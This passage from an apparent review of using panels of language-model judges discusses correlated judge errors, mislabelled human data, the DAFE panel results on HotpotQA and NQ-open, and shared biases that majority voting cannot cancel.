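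Some of the measured correlation between judges' errors may come from wrong human labels. When a label is wrong, accurate judges will nearly all appear to make the same mistake. If judges independently misjudge 3% of answers and 3% of the labels are wrong, each judge's measured accuracy will be 94.2%, and their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.47, although their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on ten weak judges, whose real errors far outnumbered the apparent errors caused by wrong labels. Their result for the three leading models could be more sensitive to wrong labels.

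Correlated votes also make confidence intervals too narrow if each vote is counted as an independent observation. Three verdicts on each of 500 answers provide less information than 1,500 independent verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair once.

### Better results on short answers

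Panels have done better at comparing short answers with a reference, a task that none of these correlation studies tested. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as judges and added GPT-3.5 only when the two disagreed. This gives the same verdict as a majority vote of all three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. On TriviaQA, the first two judges disagreed on at most 20.3% of any one model's answers.

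The table shows kappa with the majority of three human graders for answers from four models.

| Answering model | HotpotQA, best member | HotpotQA, panel | NQ-open, best member | NQ-open, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.899 | 0.953 | 0.833 | 0.927 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.884 | 0.956 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.940 | 0.973 | 0.879 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.851 | 0.953 |

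The panel beat its best member every time, and also on two other datasets. If people accepted half of Llama's answers on NQ-open, the kappas imply that the three judges were wrong on about 8%, 10% and 13% of them. If the judges' errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 3.1%, close to the 3.7% that the panel's kappa implies. On HotpotQA, independent errors would leave the majority wrong on 1.2%, but the panel's kappa implies 2.4%, so the judges shared more of their errors there.

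A mixture of strict and lenient judges may explain part of this success. Badshah and Sajjad found that GPT-3.5 often rejected right answers for differences in wording or detail, while Mistral 7B sometimes ignored the reference. A wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance can't both occur on the same answer, because the answer is either right or wrong. Current judges probably differ less in strictness, so panels of them may not produce the same gain.

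Results on other tasks are mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Together they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every individual combination. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with human consensus, compared with 0.75 for the best single judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three judges raised weighted kappa by up to 0.15 over the best single judge. *GPBam* takes the median of three judges' scores, which limits the effect of one unusually harsh or generous judge.

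### Errors that no vote can remove

Suppose each judge's score for an answer is the true score $t$, plus an error $b$ that all the judges share, plus an error $u_i$ of its own. The panel's average is

$$\bar{x} = t + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, their sum divided by $n$ approaches zero as the panel grows, but $b$ stays the same. *RoPoLL* (2026) therefore argues for plain averaging only when the judges' errors centre on zero.

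An earlier test in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) gives an example of such a shared error. Three judges voted on 100 answers from each of three models on each of three datasets. None of the panel's nine scores was higher than the human score, so voting had not cancelled the judges' strictness. On HotpotQA, all three scores were one point below the human scores, but on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they were two to seven points below.

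Another likely cause is that the judges have learned the same false information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong options more often, even if they came from different companies. A reference answer can correct such an error, but all the judges that follow it will miss whatever it leaves out.

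Weighting the votes can't help when every judge is wrong. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, so no rule that picks one of their labels could have exceeded 94.9% accuracy. The rules he tried scored far lower. Weighting judges by their past accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%, and a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%.

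Unanimity is still a useful sign that a judgement is correct. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on engineering drawings, the majority vote of three judges matched a person's judgement on 86 of 90 answers, and agreement was higher when the vote was unanimous. Kohli's nine judges chose the same label for 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. People checking only the split votes would have had to review 681 pairs and would still have missed those 29 errors.
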